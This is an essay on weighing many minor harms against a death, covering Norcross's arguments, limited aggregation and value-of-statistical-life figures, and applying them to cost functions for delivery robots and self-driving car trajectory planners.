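Anyone who thinks that people and robots should both maximise expected utility, but that headaches cannot add up to a death, has to drop the third assumption. The robot can then prefer an option that is worse for everyone affected. Suppose it scores one headache at −1 and two at −1.5. The first lottery, in which exactly one person gets a headache, scores −1, and the second, with a 50% chance that both do, scores −0.75. The robot would still prefer the second if that chance rose to 60%, because it would score −0.9, but Alice and Bob would then each face a 60% chance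 of a headache instead of 50%. They would both object to the robot's not adding their headaches, even though one may object to adding on the ground that people are separate and nobody feels the total.

A commenter on *Seq Rerun Torture vs Dust Specks* argues, without using probabilities, that harms to different people can be added up. In a small version of the argument, four people have 0, 0, 1 and 2 units of pain. Giving one more unit to each of the last three makes the levels 0, 1, 2 and 3. Giving three units to the first person instead makes them 3, 0, 1 and 2. Both outcomes contain the same four levels and differ only in who has which, so an impartial robot must count three small increases as exactly as bad as one large one. With a trillion people and a trillion levels, the small increase could be a speck of dust and the large one torture.

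The argument works only if people are already spread out along the whole scale, from no pain to nearly the worst pain. In Yudkowsky's case, the people who get the specks may all be comfortable. To reach his conclusion, one must also assume that a speck is at least as bad for a comfortable person as for someone already in agony.

### From a death to a headache in small steps

Norcross considers the claim that one death is worse than any number of minor headaches. This sounds plausible, but the same can't be true of every harm that is worse than a headache. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a headache, yet it would be absurd to give billions of people headaches to prevent one sprain. Norcross builds a sequence from such comparisons. The numbers in the version below are invented.

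| Harm to each person | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Death | 1 |
| Full-body paralysis | 100 |
| Loss of a hand | 10,000 |
| Broken ankle | 1 million |
| Sprained ankle | 100 million |
| Minor headache | 10 billion |

Each row describes a somewhat milder harm to a hundred times as many people, and each seems worse than the row above. If these comparisons are right and "worse than" is transitive, ten billion headaches are worse than a death. A reader who doubts one of the comparisons can multiply by 10,000 instead of 100, which makes the final number larger but still finite. The argument resembles the earlier one that led from a bruise to a small risk of death, but it varies the number of people instead of the probability.

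One can accept the conclusion, deny that one of the rows is worse than the row above it, or give up transitivity. Someone who denies one of these comparisons must hold that some harm is so serious that no number of slightly milder harms can outweigh it. Death is the most likely candidate. Norcross asks whether anyone can honestly believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, and he finds it even less plausible that a harm milder than death could have this status.

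A defender can answer that the boundary is vague, like the boundary between a heap and a few grains. Norcross, discussing a similar chain of pains, replies that there must still be a first item that is no longer clearly above the boundary, and then the comparison between it and the item before it is no longer clearly true either. That is right, but everyone has to accept the same consequence for the heap, where each step looks just as obvious.

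Giving up transitivity is much harder for a robot. In Norcross's illustration, a runaway trolley with three cars approaches a fork with three tracks. Cars on the left track will kill one person, cars on the middle track will break a million people's legs, and cars on the right track will give ten billion people mild headaches. If the driver does nothing, one car goes down each track, causing all three harms. The driver can instead send all the cars down a single track. Suppose the driver ranks the death as better than the broken legs, the broken legs as better than the headaches, and the headaches as better than the death. Then for every track there is a better one. A robot driver with this ranking has no utility function and no best option, but it must still choose a track because doing nothing is the worst option. It would also pay a small fee to switch from each track to the one it ranks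 higher, so it could keep switching among the three until its money ran out.

Larry Temkin, who also questioned continuity, has argued that "better than" is intransitive. He adapts an example by Stuart Rachels about the pains within one very long life. The sequence starts with two years of excruciating torture, and at each step the pain becomes a little less intense but lasts twice as long. Each step seems worse than the one before. Yet a mild hangnail that lasts a whole life, however long, seems better than two years of torture.

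Norcross does not trust this last judgement. After 24 steps, the hangnail lasts more than 32 million years, which nobody can imagine. Two years of torture in a life that long are proportional to 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years. If those minutes are spread out as ten seconds every five years, the torture no longer seems clearly worse than a permanent hangnail.

Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about large numbers of people. He cites research in which people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one, and the same amount to save 50,000 lives as to save 5,000. This is good evidence that feelings do not grow in proportion to numbers. It is weaker evidence that the badness of headaches does, since these feelings would also be wrong if the badness grew more slowly. *Human errors, human values* argues that there is no point in trying to build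 human values into a machine until there is a general way to tell whether rounding tiny harms down to zero is a mistake or a value.

### A ceiling on minor harms

A designer can keep all four axioms and still protect the baby by putting a ceiling on the total for headaches. Suppose a death has a badness of 1,000,000 and $n$ headaches together have a badness of

$$B(n)=\frac{500{,}000\,n}{n+500{,}000}$$

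One headache then counts as almost exactly 1, a million headaches as about 333,333, and ten billion as 499,975. The total never reaches half the weight of one death, so preventing any number of headaches cannot justify a certain death.

However, the robot will sometimes choose lotteries that are worse for everyone, as it did with Alice and Bob. It also has to know how many headaches there are elsewhere. If a billion people already have one, a million more add only about 0.25, a quarter of what the first headache added. The robot would then have little reason to bring medicine to a town of a million people with headaches. Yudkowsky objects to making the value of helping some people depend on how many others are suffering when he says that three lives are one and one and one, whatever is happening to billions of others.

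The baby is also less protected when the rescue is uncertain. With ten billion headaches at stake, the robot passes the pond if its chance of saving her is slightly below a half. The designer could lower the ceiling from 500,000 to 1,000, but the robot would still pass by if the chance were below about 1 in 1,000. Although the formula ensures that headaches never outweigh a certain death, continuity implies that they outweigh some risk of death.

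A ceiling also has to break the chain from death to headaches somewhere. Temkin suggested a scale on which two years of torture score 7 out of 10 and a hangnail can never score more than 1. Norcross points out that if every step makes things worse, the score must keep rising from 7 and cannot end up below 1. But the break can be fairly mild. Suppose a million broken ankles score 1,100,000 and the ceiling for sprains is 900,000. Then no number of sprains outweighs a million broken ankles, but a few dozen may still outweigh a single broken ankle. This is easier to believe than the claim that one broken ankle is worse than any number of sprains, because hardly anyone has firm views about how a million broken ankles compare with a trillion sprains.

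### Claims of similar strength

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve and others have proposed limited aggregation, the view that people's claims to help may be added up only if they are close enough in strength to the strongest claim they compete with. Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats*, give two judgements this view is meant to reconcile. It seems right to save 1,000 people from full-body paralysis rather than one person from death, but wrong to leave Jones in agony so that football fans can watch a match, however many fans there are. A robot that followed this view would ignore the headaches and stop for the baby, but it might leave her to prevent a thousand cases of paralysis.

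Limited aggregation can rank options inconsistently. Suppose that one death weighs as much as 10 severe illnesses, and 10 severe illnesses as much as 1,000 mild ones, which are the exchange rates Bourguignon and Mossé use. Suppose also that mild illnesses are too weak to count against a death. A hospital robot can take medicine to only one of three wards, which hold one dying patient, 11 severely ill patients and 1,200 mildly ill ones. The severely ill outweigh the dying patient, the mildly ill outweigh the severely ill, and the dying patient takes precedence over the mildly ill. These pairwise rankings form a cycle, as in the trolley case.

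Voorhoeve's version sets aside any claim too weak to compete with the strongest one, so when all three wards are waiting, the robot goes to the severely ill. If a nurse takes care of the dying patient, the robot switches to the mildly ill, although nothing has changed for the patients in the other two wards. This violates a requirement stated in *Why you must maximize expected utility*: an agent that chooses A when only A and B are available must not choose B when C is added. In a doctoral thesis on the problem, Van Gils calls this approach the Relevance View and concludes that every version of it works only for one or two groups of claimants, fewer than a hospital usually has.

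Other versions compare claims in smaller groups. Bourguignon and Mossé describe a difficulty for these versions, in which adding the same illnesses to both sides reverses the decision. At first the choice is between one dying patient and 1,001 people with a mild illness, and the rescuer should save the dying patient. Then ten severely ill people join each side. The ten on the second side balance the death, and the 1,001 mild illnesses outweigh the ten severe illnesses on the first side, so the rescuer should now abandon the dying patient. Some defenders accept this reversal. Bourguignon and Mossé reply that these defenders let a single mild illness, the 1,001st, break a tie in which a life is at stake. They say this fits badly with the common view that one should toss a coin between two dying people rather than let a third person's sore throat decide.

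Risk causes another difficulty. Suppose a fleet of robots can deliver headache pills to ten million people, each of whom would face a one-in-a-million risk of being run over and killed by a robot. Everybody would rather have the pill and the risk than neither. If the strength of a claim depends on a person's chances beforehand, each claim against being run over is weak, and the fleet may operate, although about ten people will die. If it depends on what actually happens to people, there will almost certainly be deaths, headaches cannot count against them, and the fleet must not operate, even though all ten million people want it to. The first answer seems better, but it makes the permissibility of the deliveries depend on whether the victims can be identified in advance. If somebody could predict which ten people would die but had no way to protect them, their claims would be against certain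 death, and the same deliveries would become wrong.

### Speed limits

Norcross's main reply to people who find it monstrous to weigh many headaches against a life is that they already accept a similar trade-off. Thousands of Americans die in road accidents every year, and a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many of them. Higher limits give everyone else convenience, yet most people do not think it wrong not to have the lower limit. Some readers answer that Norcross has convinced them it is wrong. He replies that the same reasoning supports a limit of 40, then 30, and finally a ban on private cars.

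He then looks for a difference between the speed-limit case and the headache case. Nobody can say which victims a lower limit would have saved, but he does not think this matters. If accidents had killed almost everyone in New York, a governor who bombed the city without knowing who the survivors were would do no less wrong than one who had first learned their names. Many drivers accept the risk and benefit from the higher limit, but the victims include children, pedestrians and people who never go near a car but die from the extra pollution. Nor would the headache case seem any better if the person who had to die also had a headache.

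It may also be worse to kill someone than to let them die. Norcross answers that the difference would have to make killing one person worse than letting any number die. In that case it would be wrong to shoot one man to stop a bomb about to kill everyone on Earth, including him. The objection also doesn't apply to the robot at the pond, which kills nobody.

In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), Norcross gives another argument, based on small risks. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since that risk would kill five of them on average. If a day-long headache is worse for each of them than the risk, then five million such headaches are worse than one death. One can resist this conclusion by denying that what is better for each person is always better overall, but that means giving up the sort of unanimity on which Harsanyi's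 theorem relies.

The most promising difference is that a higher speed limit can be worth the risk for nearly everyone exposed to it, while the baby gets nothing in return for drowning. But before anyone knows who will fall into the pond, a rule that sends the robot on to cure ten billion headaches might also offer each person relief in exchange for a one-in-ten-billion risk of drowning. Anyone who defends higher speed limits as worth the risk in advance has to accept this rule too, or explain why it matters that the robot can now see the baby.

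Societies do not simply add up benefits and harms either. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating observes that American environmental, health and safety rules commonly require more precaution than is efficient. He defends them on the ground that serious injury deprives people of a normal life in a way that missing a benefit does not. Speed limits show that people will accept some deaths in exchange for many small conveniences, but not that they will do so at a constant rate or in every kind of case. A company that lets its delivery robots travel at 30 km/h instead of 10 makes such a trade, but it can still program them to stop and help a drowning child.

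## A price on small risks of death

People who vote for a higher speed limit trade some deaths for convenience without having to state an exchange rate, but regulators often have to state one. When a US agency compares the cost of a safety rule with the deaths the rule would prevent, it uses the value of a statistical life, which is the total people pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one expected death avoided.

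Suppose that each of 10,000 people faces a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year and would pay 1,000 dollars to remove it. Removing the risk for all of them prevents one death on average, and together they would pay 10 million dollars. Dividing one person's payment by the cut in that person's risk gives the same figure:

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1/10{,}000}=10{,}000{,}000$$

In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency gives the example of 100,000 people who each pay 100 dollars to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they pay 10 million dollars and can expect one fewer death, so the "value of a statistical life" is 10 million dollars. The agency has proposed dropping that name because it suggests a mugger demanding "your money or your life". It would instead quote a price per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. On that scale, 10 million dollars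 per statistical life is 10 dollars per micro-risk.

### Wages and surveys

Much of the evidence comes from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays 1,000 dollars more, workers who take the riskier job are accepting 10 million dollars per expected death. EPA based its standard figure on 26 studies, 21 of which used wage data.

Real jobs differ in more than their risk of death. A roofer's pay also depends on skill, weather and the strength of the union, so it is hard to tell how much of it pays for the danger. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) mentions this problem and two others: people in dangerous jobs do not have typical preferences, and people are bad at judging small changes in risk. Misjudged risks can greatly distort the estimate. If a roofer takes the extra 1,000 dollars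 believing that the added risk is 1 in 50,000, he is asking for 50 million dollars per expected death, but an economist who knows the true risk is 1 in 10,000 will record 10 million.

The alternative is to ask people what they would pay. Surveys can cover risks that wages do not reflect, such as the risk of a child dying of cancer, but respondents don't actually have to pay, and their answers may not vary enough with the size of the risk. Someone who offers 100 dollars to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the same amount to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 implicitly values a life at 10 million dollars in the first answer and 1 million in the second. Yudkowsky's figures on wilderness areas show the same insensitivity to numbers. Abdel Haq and colleagues avoid probabilities by having Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 choose between whole life stories with different incomes and ages at death.

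### The official figures

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department of Health and Human Services uses almost the same central estimate, $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The high estimate is more than three times the low one, and that range is more informative than the agreement between the two departments.

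Health officials also value years of life. Kearsley divides 14.1 million dollars by 23.1, the number of years an average 40-year-old has left, discounted at 3% a year, and gets about 611,000 dollars per year. For a quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in poor health as a fraction of a healthy one, the figure is 726,000 dollars. The British Treasury's figure was 70,000 pounds in 2020–21 prices, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025). Inflation and the exchange rate explain only a small part of the gap, so a robot maker that followed official values in both countries would build machines that took much more care of Americans than of Britons.

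People also disagree about whether the value should depend on age. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, adopted guidance that doubled the value for people under 18, to $26 million, to test how much its results depended on the assumption. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission objected that the evidence came from only four survey studies, with samples such as parents in Milan and Orlando, and that a person's value would halve on their eighteenth birthday. It also cited the outcry in 2003 when EPA applied a "senior discount" to people over 65. The commission has returned to one value for all ages, although a child who dies loses more years than a pensioner does. Whether to adjust for age is at least partly a moral question, which better surveys could not settle.

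Injuries count as fractions of a life. The table shows 14.2 million dollars multiplied by each fraction in *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the agency that regulates trucks and buses. A self-driving car also needs injury estimates, but it has to produce them while it drives.

| Injury | Fraction of a life | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | 42,600 |
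| Moderate | 0.047 | 667,400 |
| Serious | 0.105 | 1,491,000 |
| Severe | 0.266 | 3,777,200 |
| Critical | 0.593 | 8,420,600 |
| Fatal | 1 | 14,200,000 |

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's estimates of crash costs include medical bills, lost work, traffic delays and damaged property. In 2023 dollars, the agency puts the cost of a fatal crash involving a large truck at about $15.2 million and one in which nobody is hurt at about $49,000. One fatal crash therefore counts as much as about 308 crashes that damage only property.

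### A bumper for delivery robots

Suppose a company runs 10,000 delivery robots on city pavements. It could fit them all with padded bumpers for 1,200 dollars per robot per year, or 12 million in total. Its engineers expect the bumpers to prevent one death every ten years and, each year, one serious injury, four moderate ones and 200 minor ones. (These figures are invented.) In units of one life, the yearly benefit is

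$$0.1+1\times0.105+4\times0.047+200\times0.003=0.993$$

At 14.2 million dollars per life, this is worth 14.1 million dollars, so the company should fit the bumpers, even before it counts any saving on medical bills. At Kearsley's low estimate, the benefit would be about 6.6 million dollars, so the company should not fit them. The decision changes at about 12.1 million dollars per life. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending, calls this break-even point a "switching value" and requires analysts to calculate it for the option they prefer.

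The minor injuries account for 60% of the benefit. Without them, the benefit would be 5.6 million dollars and the robots would go without bumpers. The bumpers also prevent deaths, but the same scale would favour a design that prevented 400 more minor injuries a year and killed one more person, since 400 × 0.003 = 1.2. Anyone who denies that many headaches can outweigh a death should object to this use of the scale too.

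### From a small risk to a certain death

EPA warns that its figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. One can see why by working out what one person would pay as the risk grows. Suppose that a woman has 1 million dollars, including her future earnings, that living with wealth $w$ has a utility of $w^{0.1}$ for her, and that death has a utility of 0. The most she would pay to remove a risk $p$ is the amount $x$ for which

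$$(w-x)^{0.1}=(1-p)\,w^{0.1}$$

The left side is the utility of surviving for certain with less money, and the right side is the expected utility of keeping the money and running the risk. The least she would accept to run the risk is the amount $y$ for which

$$(1-p)(w+y)^{0.1}=w^{0.1}$$

| Risk of death | Most she would pay to remove it (dollars) | Least she would accept to run it (dollars) | Risk × 10 million (dollars) |
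|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 95,600 | 105,700 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 651,000 | 1.87 million | 1 million |
| 1 in 2 | 999,000 | 1.02 billion | 5 million |
| Certain | 1 million | No sum is enough | 10 million |

For small risks, all three columns match, and a survey would correctly put her value of a statistical life at 10 million dollars. For large risks, the columns differ, because she cannot pay more than she has and money is no use to her if she is dead. Yet she obeys all four axioms, and death has a finite utility for her. Expected-utility theory therefore implies that she will accept money for a small risk of death, but not that her death has a price in money.

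A robot's designer can easily confuse the price of a small risk of death with the price of a certain death. If the designer enters 14.2 million dollars as the loss from a death, the robot multiplies this number by the probability of death, however high it is. It will then accept a one-in-a-million risk of killing a pedestrian for any benefit above 14.20 dollars, which is close to what people accept for themselves. But in a burning warehouse it will also leave a trapped worker to die to save 15 million dollars' worth of stock. Multiplying the value of a life by a thousand would make the robot save the worker, but it would then refuse any trip that carried a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone and was worth less than 14,200 dollars.

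There is a serious case for using the same figure for identified and unidentified people. If ten million people with the woman's wealth and preferences each lose one dollar, their combined loss of utility is about equal to the loss from one of them dying. A robot that added up everyone's utilities, in line with Harsanyi's theorem, would therefore spend up to 10 million dollars, spread across many people, to save a life, whether or not it knew whose life it was. Spending 100 million dollars to rescue one trapped worker would mean forgoing safety measures that could have saved ten other people, who also have names and families, at 10 million dollars each.

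People do not usually behave this way. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public sends money for a named little girl's operation but hardly notices when hospitals decline for lack of taxes and more people die. This could be a failure of imagination. A better reason to treat the trapped worker differently is that he, like the baby in the pond, gets nothing in return for dying. He also depends completely on the robot in front of him.

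The official figures suit decisions such as whether to fit bumpers or how fast a fleet should travel. When the robot can see that a person is likely to die, the designer could add a hard constraint like the hospital robot's and choose the probability of death at which it takes over. EPA notes that its rules typically cut risks by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year, so there is little evidence for the official figure above that level. The amount the woman would pay to avoid a risk and the amount she would accept to bear it differ by about a tenth when the risk is 1 in 100, and by a factor of almost three when it is 1 in 10.

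### Wealth, consent and taboo

Even for small risks, willingness to pay depends on wealth. Kearsley assumes that the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income as the country gets richer. If the same proportion held between individuals, the value for someone with half the average income would be half the average. US agencies avoid this by using one average value for everyone, but a robot that inferred values from its customers' spending on safety might drive more carefully in rich districts.

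HM Treasury's manual has a formula that can correct for wealth. It multiplies a group's benefits by a weight, which is the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3. A household on half the median income gets a weight of about 2.46, so if it would pay 500 pounds where a median household would pay 1,000, its payment counts as about 1,230. A uniform value can also hurt the poor. If the bumpers raise the price of deliveries, poorer customers pay more for safety than many of them would choose to.

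A roofer agrees to his job and is paid for its risks, but a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot has neither agreed to the risk nor been paid for it. EPA acknowledges that a policy can pass its benefit-cost test even if some people lose, as long as the winners could in principle compensate them. The test does not require the winners to do so, and people who are killed cannot be compensated. Requiring every pedestrian's consent would let one objector ban all traffic, so it is more reasonable to ask that the people who bear the risk share in the benefits and have a political say in the rules.

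The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson raises a deeper objection in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), arguing that goods differ in how we should value them, as well as in how much. We may use a commodity for our own purposes and trade it away, but we owe people respect. She also doubts that wages show what workers think their lives are worth, since a man may take a dangerous job to feed his children. Her objection is strong against treating 14.2 million dollars as what a person is worth, but weaker against using the figure to choose a bumper, because respecting pedestrians does not settle how much padding a company should buy.

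The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied how people react to such trades in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). Participants read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to pay for a five-year-old boy's liver transplant. In one version, the administrator could instead keep a million dollars for the hospital's other needs. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value against money. In another version, the administrator could save only one of two children. The experimenters also varied which option he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

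Participants thought better of the hospital administrator if he took a long time to choose between two children. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to choose between saving Johnny and keeping the money for the hospital's other needs, even if he saved Johnny in the end. This shows that people condemn the weighing itself, but not that they are right to, since those other needs presumably included patients who were not named in the story. A robot maker still has reason to worry about the result, because a number in its code is permanent evidence that somebody weighed lives against money.

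### Refusing to name a figure

Defenders of official values reply that nobody can avoid putting a price on life, because every safety decision implies one. The engineer Robert J. Marks makes this argument in Mind Matters' *AI Ethics and the Value of Human Life*. An armoured Humvee protects its driver better than a cheap motorcycle but costs more than twenty times as much, and most people buy something in between. He concludes that the programmers of self-driving cars will set an implicit price "one way or another".

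Implicit prices can also be inconsistent. Suppose a robot maker refuses to put a price on preventing a death, spends 30 million dollars on a brake that prevents one, and rejects ten warning systems that would each have prevented one for 3 million. It could have prevented ten deaths for the same money. This is a good argument for comparing safety measures with each other, and the company could do that by fixing a budget and preventing as many deaths as possible within it. The argument does not show that the budget should match what people say they would pay, and Anderson could accept it while denying that the implied price justifies anything.

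In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting ozone and fine particles, including avoided deaths, because it considers the estimates too uncertain (ABC News, 2026). Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, replied to critics that EPA would still consider lives saved when it set limits. But the agency still states the costs to industry in dollars. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) concludes that in practice the health effects get no monetary value, and the research institute Resources for the Future (2026) argues that this biases the analysis towards weaker rules. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks, called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented", according to Carrier Management (2026).

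Uncertainty is a reason to give a range, as Kearsley does. Even an agency that distrusts its estimates of deaths can calculate a switching value, which here is the number of extra deaths that would cancel a rule's savings. EPA (2026) estimates that a rule for gas turbines will save operators $34 million to $87 million by 2032, discounted at 3% a year. Over the same period, emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone and fine particles, could fall by 765 tons or rise by 220 tons. At the Department of Transportation's 2024 value of $13.7 million per life, about two and a half extra deaths would cancel the lower estimate of the savings, and a little over six would cancel the higher one.

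## Deaths, injuries, delay and comfort in a self-driving car's cost function

A self-driving car has to weigh possible injuries against delay repeatedly while it is moving, and nobody checks the result before the car acts on it. Its designers therefore write a cost function, a formula that scores each option by its drawbacks, and the car takes the option with the lowest score. If every term in the formula is an expected value, this amounts to maximising expected utility, with costs as negative utilities.

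In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe a cost function that covers injuries, delay and comfort. They have published the code, and the formulas show how the car would trade these off against one another.

### From a possible path to a risk

The planner generates many trajectories, which are possible paths with a speed at each point. It estimates the risk each trajectory poses to each road user, including the car's own passengers. It then sorts the trajectories into four validity levels and, from the highest non-empty level, picks the one with the lowest cost. It repeats this process after each time step.

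Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. If a trajectory carries a 2% chance of hitting a cyclist and the harm would be 0.5, the cyclist's risk is 0.01. The probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go.

Harm runs from 0 to 1. It is the modelled probability that a person suffers at least a serious injury, which is level 3 on a standard medical scale, and Geisslinger and colleagues estimated it from US crash records. The main input is how much the crash changes a person's speed. When road users A and B collide, the change for A is

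$$\Delta v_A=s\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

where $m$ stands for mass and $s$ for the closing speed, which is the speed of one road user relative to the other and depends on the angle at which they meet. When a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), the pedestrian's speed changes by 13.3 metres per second and the car's by 0.7. An S-shaped curve then turns the change in speed into harm:

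$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The constants come from the crash records. One depends on where the impact occurs, and there is one set for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong injury. But the cost function must have a number for each, and $H$ treats every injury from "serious" upwards the same. A death therefore counts as much as a broken thigh bone, whereas US agencies give a serious injury about a tenth of the weight of a death. This matters most in fast crashes, because the curve flattens there. With invented constants of $c_0=6$, $c_1=0.4$ and $c_{\text{area}}=0$, harm is 0.88 when the crash changes the person's speed by 20 metres per second and 0.98 when it changes it by 25. Braking enough to reduce the change from 25 to 20 barely improves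 the score, although it may save the person's life. A second curve for deaths would fix this, but the designer would then have to decide how much worse a death is than a serious injury.

The planner also has to reduce each trajectory to one risk per road user, although the risk changes from moment to moment. It uses the highest value along the trajectory. Adding the values would be wrong because the chances of hitting the same cyclist at successive moments are not independent. But taking the maximum leaves out how long the danger lasts, so a car that follows a cyclist too closely for five seconds gets the same score as one that comes equally close for an instant.

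### Seconds against injuries

For an ordinary situation, the total cost of a trajectory $u$ is

$$J_{\text{total}}(u)=J_{\text{risk}}(u)+J_{\text{comfort}}(u)+J_{\text{mobility}}(u)$$

The comfort cost grows with harsh acceleration and braking, and the mobility cost grows with delay. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the car is behind a cyclist, who is the only person at risk, and the risk cost equals the cyclist's risk.

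| Trajectory | Risk | Delay and discomfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Overtake | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.027 |

The car overtakes, accepting an extra 1-in-200 chance of seriously injuring the cyclist to reduce delay and discomfort by 0.008. If that reduction corresponds to ten seconds, the car treats a serious injury as equivalent to about 21 minutes of delay, which is hard to defend. The designer can change this by multiplying the risk by a weight. If the weight exceeds 1.6, the car stays behind the cyclist.

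Official figures suggest a far larger weight. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, quotes the US Department of Transportation's values at the time of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for saving a traveller an hour. At these values, one death is equivalent to about 707,000 hours of delay, or 81 years.

Goodall also discusses a Google patent that works through such a calculation with numbers. A car is waiting behind a truck that hides the traffic light, and it could move into the left lane for a better view. The patent lists what might go wrong, rates how bad each event would be, and multiplies that rating by the event's probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a rating of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which gives a penalty of 1. Interfering with a planned right turn has a rating of only 50 but is certain to happen, so its penalty is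 50. With these numbers, the car would run a risk of up to 1 in 2,000 of hitting a pedestrian to avoid interfering with its right turn. Goodall points out that the numbers are only examples and may not resemble any that a real car uses. He sees it as an advantage of this method that investigators can trace the calculation after a crash and adjust the numbers.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final weights to a social consensus, and they allow that countries or even individuals may prefer different ones. Letting individuals choose would be risky for everyone else. As they note, passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever happens to others, and an owner in a hurry could choose a setting that saves time by putting cyclists at greater risk.

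### The maximum acceptable risk

The validity levels limit how much the sum affects the choice of trajectory. A trajectory whose risk exceeds a fixed maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level, and the car may use it only if no trajectory at a higher level is available. With a limit of 0.012, the car can no longer overtake the cyclist, so it stays behind.

Unlike the hard constraints considered for the hospital robot, this limit always leaves the car with an option. If every trajectory exceeds the limit, or none avoids a collision, the planner drops comfort and delay from the cost and minimises the risk cost alone.

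Below the limit, the exchange rate still applies. If staying behind the cyclist had a risk of 0.001 and a delay cost of 0.020, and overtaking had a risk of 0.0119 and a delay cost of 0.005, the car would overtake, making the cyclist's risk almost twelve times as high. The cost function therefore still needs a sensible weight, even with the limit.

Geisslinger and colleagues also do not set the limit. They suggest the current safety of human drivers as a first indication, but think people will demand that a machine be considerably safer. The United Nations body that writes vehicle regulations requires that automated vehicles cause no "non-tolerable risk", but does not give a number either.

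### Four terms for risk

When several people are at risk, the risk cost has four parts:

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

With $n$ road users, whose risks are $R_i$ and whose possible harms are $H_i$, they are

$$J_B=\frac1n\sum_i R_i,\qquad J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|,\qquad J_M=\left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma},\qquad J_R=\sum_i r_iR_i$$

$J_B$ is the average risk. A car that minimised only $J_B$ could put one person in great danger to make many others slightly safer. $J_E$ therefore penalises inequality, measured as the average difference in risk between two road users.

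If the equality term's weight is too large, the car can choose a worse trajectory. Suppose one trajectory gives a cyclist a risk of 0.010 and the car's passenger 0.002, while another gives both of them 0.010. With equal weights, the two terms add up to 0.006 + 0.008 = 0.014 for the first trajectory and 0.010 + 0 = 0.010 for the second. If nothing else differs, the car takes the second, which is worse for the passenger and no better for the cyclist. Philosophers call this levelling down. It can arise with any number of road users whenever $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$, because raising the safest person's risk then lowers the cost.

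$J_M$ is the worst harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely. A one-in-a-million chance of a crash with a harm of 0.5 adds almost nothing to the average risk, but it adds 0.5 to this term if $\gamma$ is 1. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore allow a larger exponent, and with $\gamma=10$ the same crash adds about 0.001. With any exponent, the cost still jumps as soon as the probability rises above zero. This violates the continuity axiom, so a planner with this term does not strictly maximise expected utility.

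The last term, $J_R$, accounts for responsibility. Each road user gets a number $r_i$ of at least 0 and less than 1, and the higher it is, the less that person's risk counts. $r_i$ rises if the person breaks traffic rules, drives a heavy vehicle or had more room to avoid the collision, as the driver behind usually does in a rear-end crash. One aim is to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of self-driving cars just because they know the cars will stop. But Geisslinger and colleagues admit that the planner will not always have the information to tell a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

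The preprint's formula for this term also seems to contain a slip, because $J_B$ divides by the number of road users and $J_R$ does not. With ten road users, a pedestrian with a responsibility of 0.3 would have a net weight of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the car would lower its cost by putting the pedestrian in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues say they designed the term to prevent this. Dividing $J_R$ by ten as well gives the pedestrian a weight of 0.1 − 0.03 = 0.07, compared with 0.1 for a blameless person.

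### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded on real roads and some constructed to be dangerous. The "ethical" planner used the cost function with equal weights, which were chosen as an example. A "selfish" planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and a "standard" planner ignored risk. The test left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

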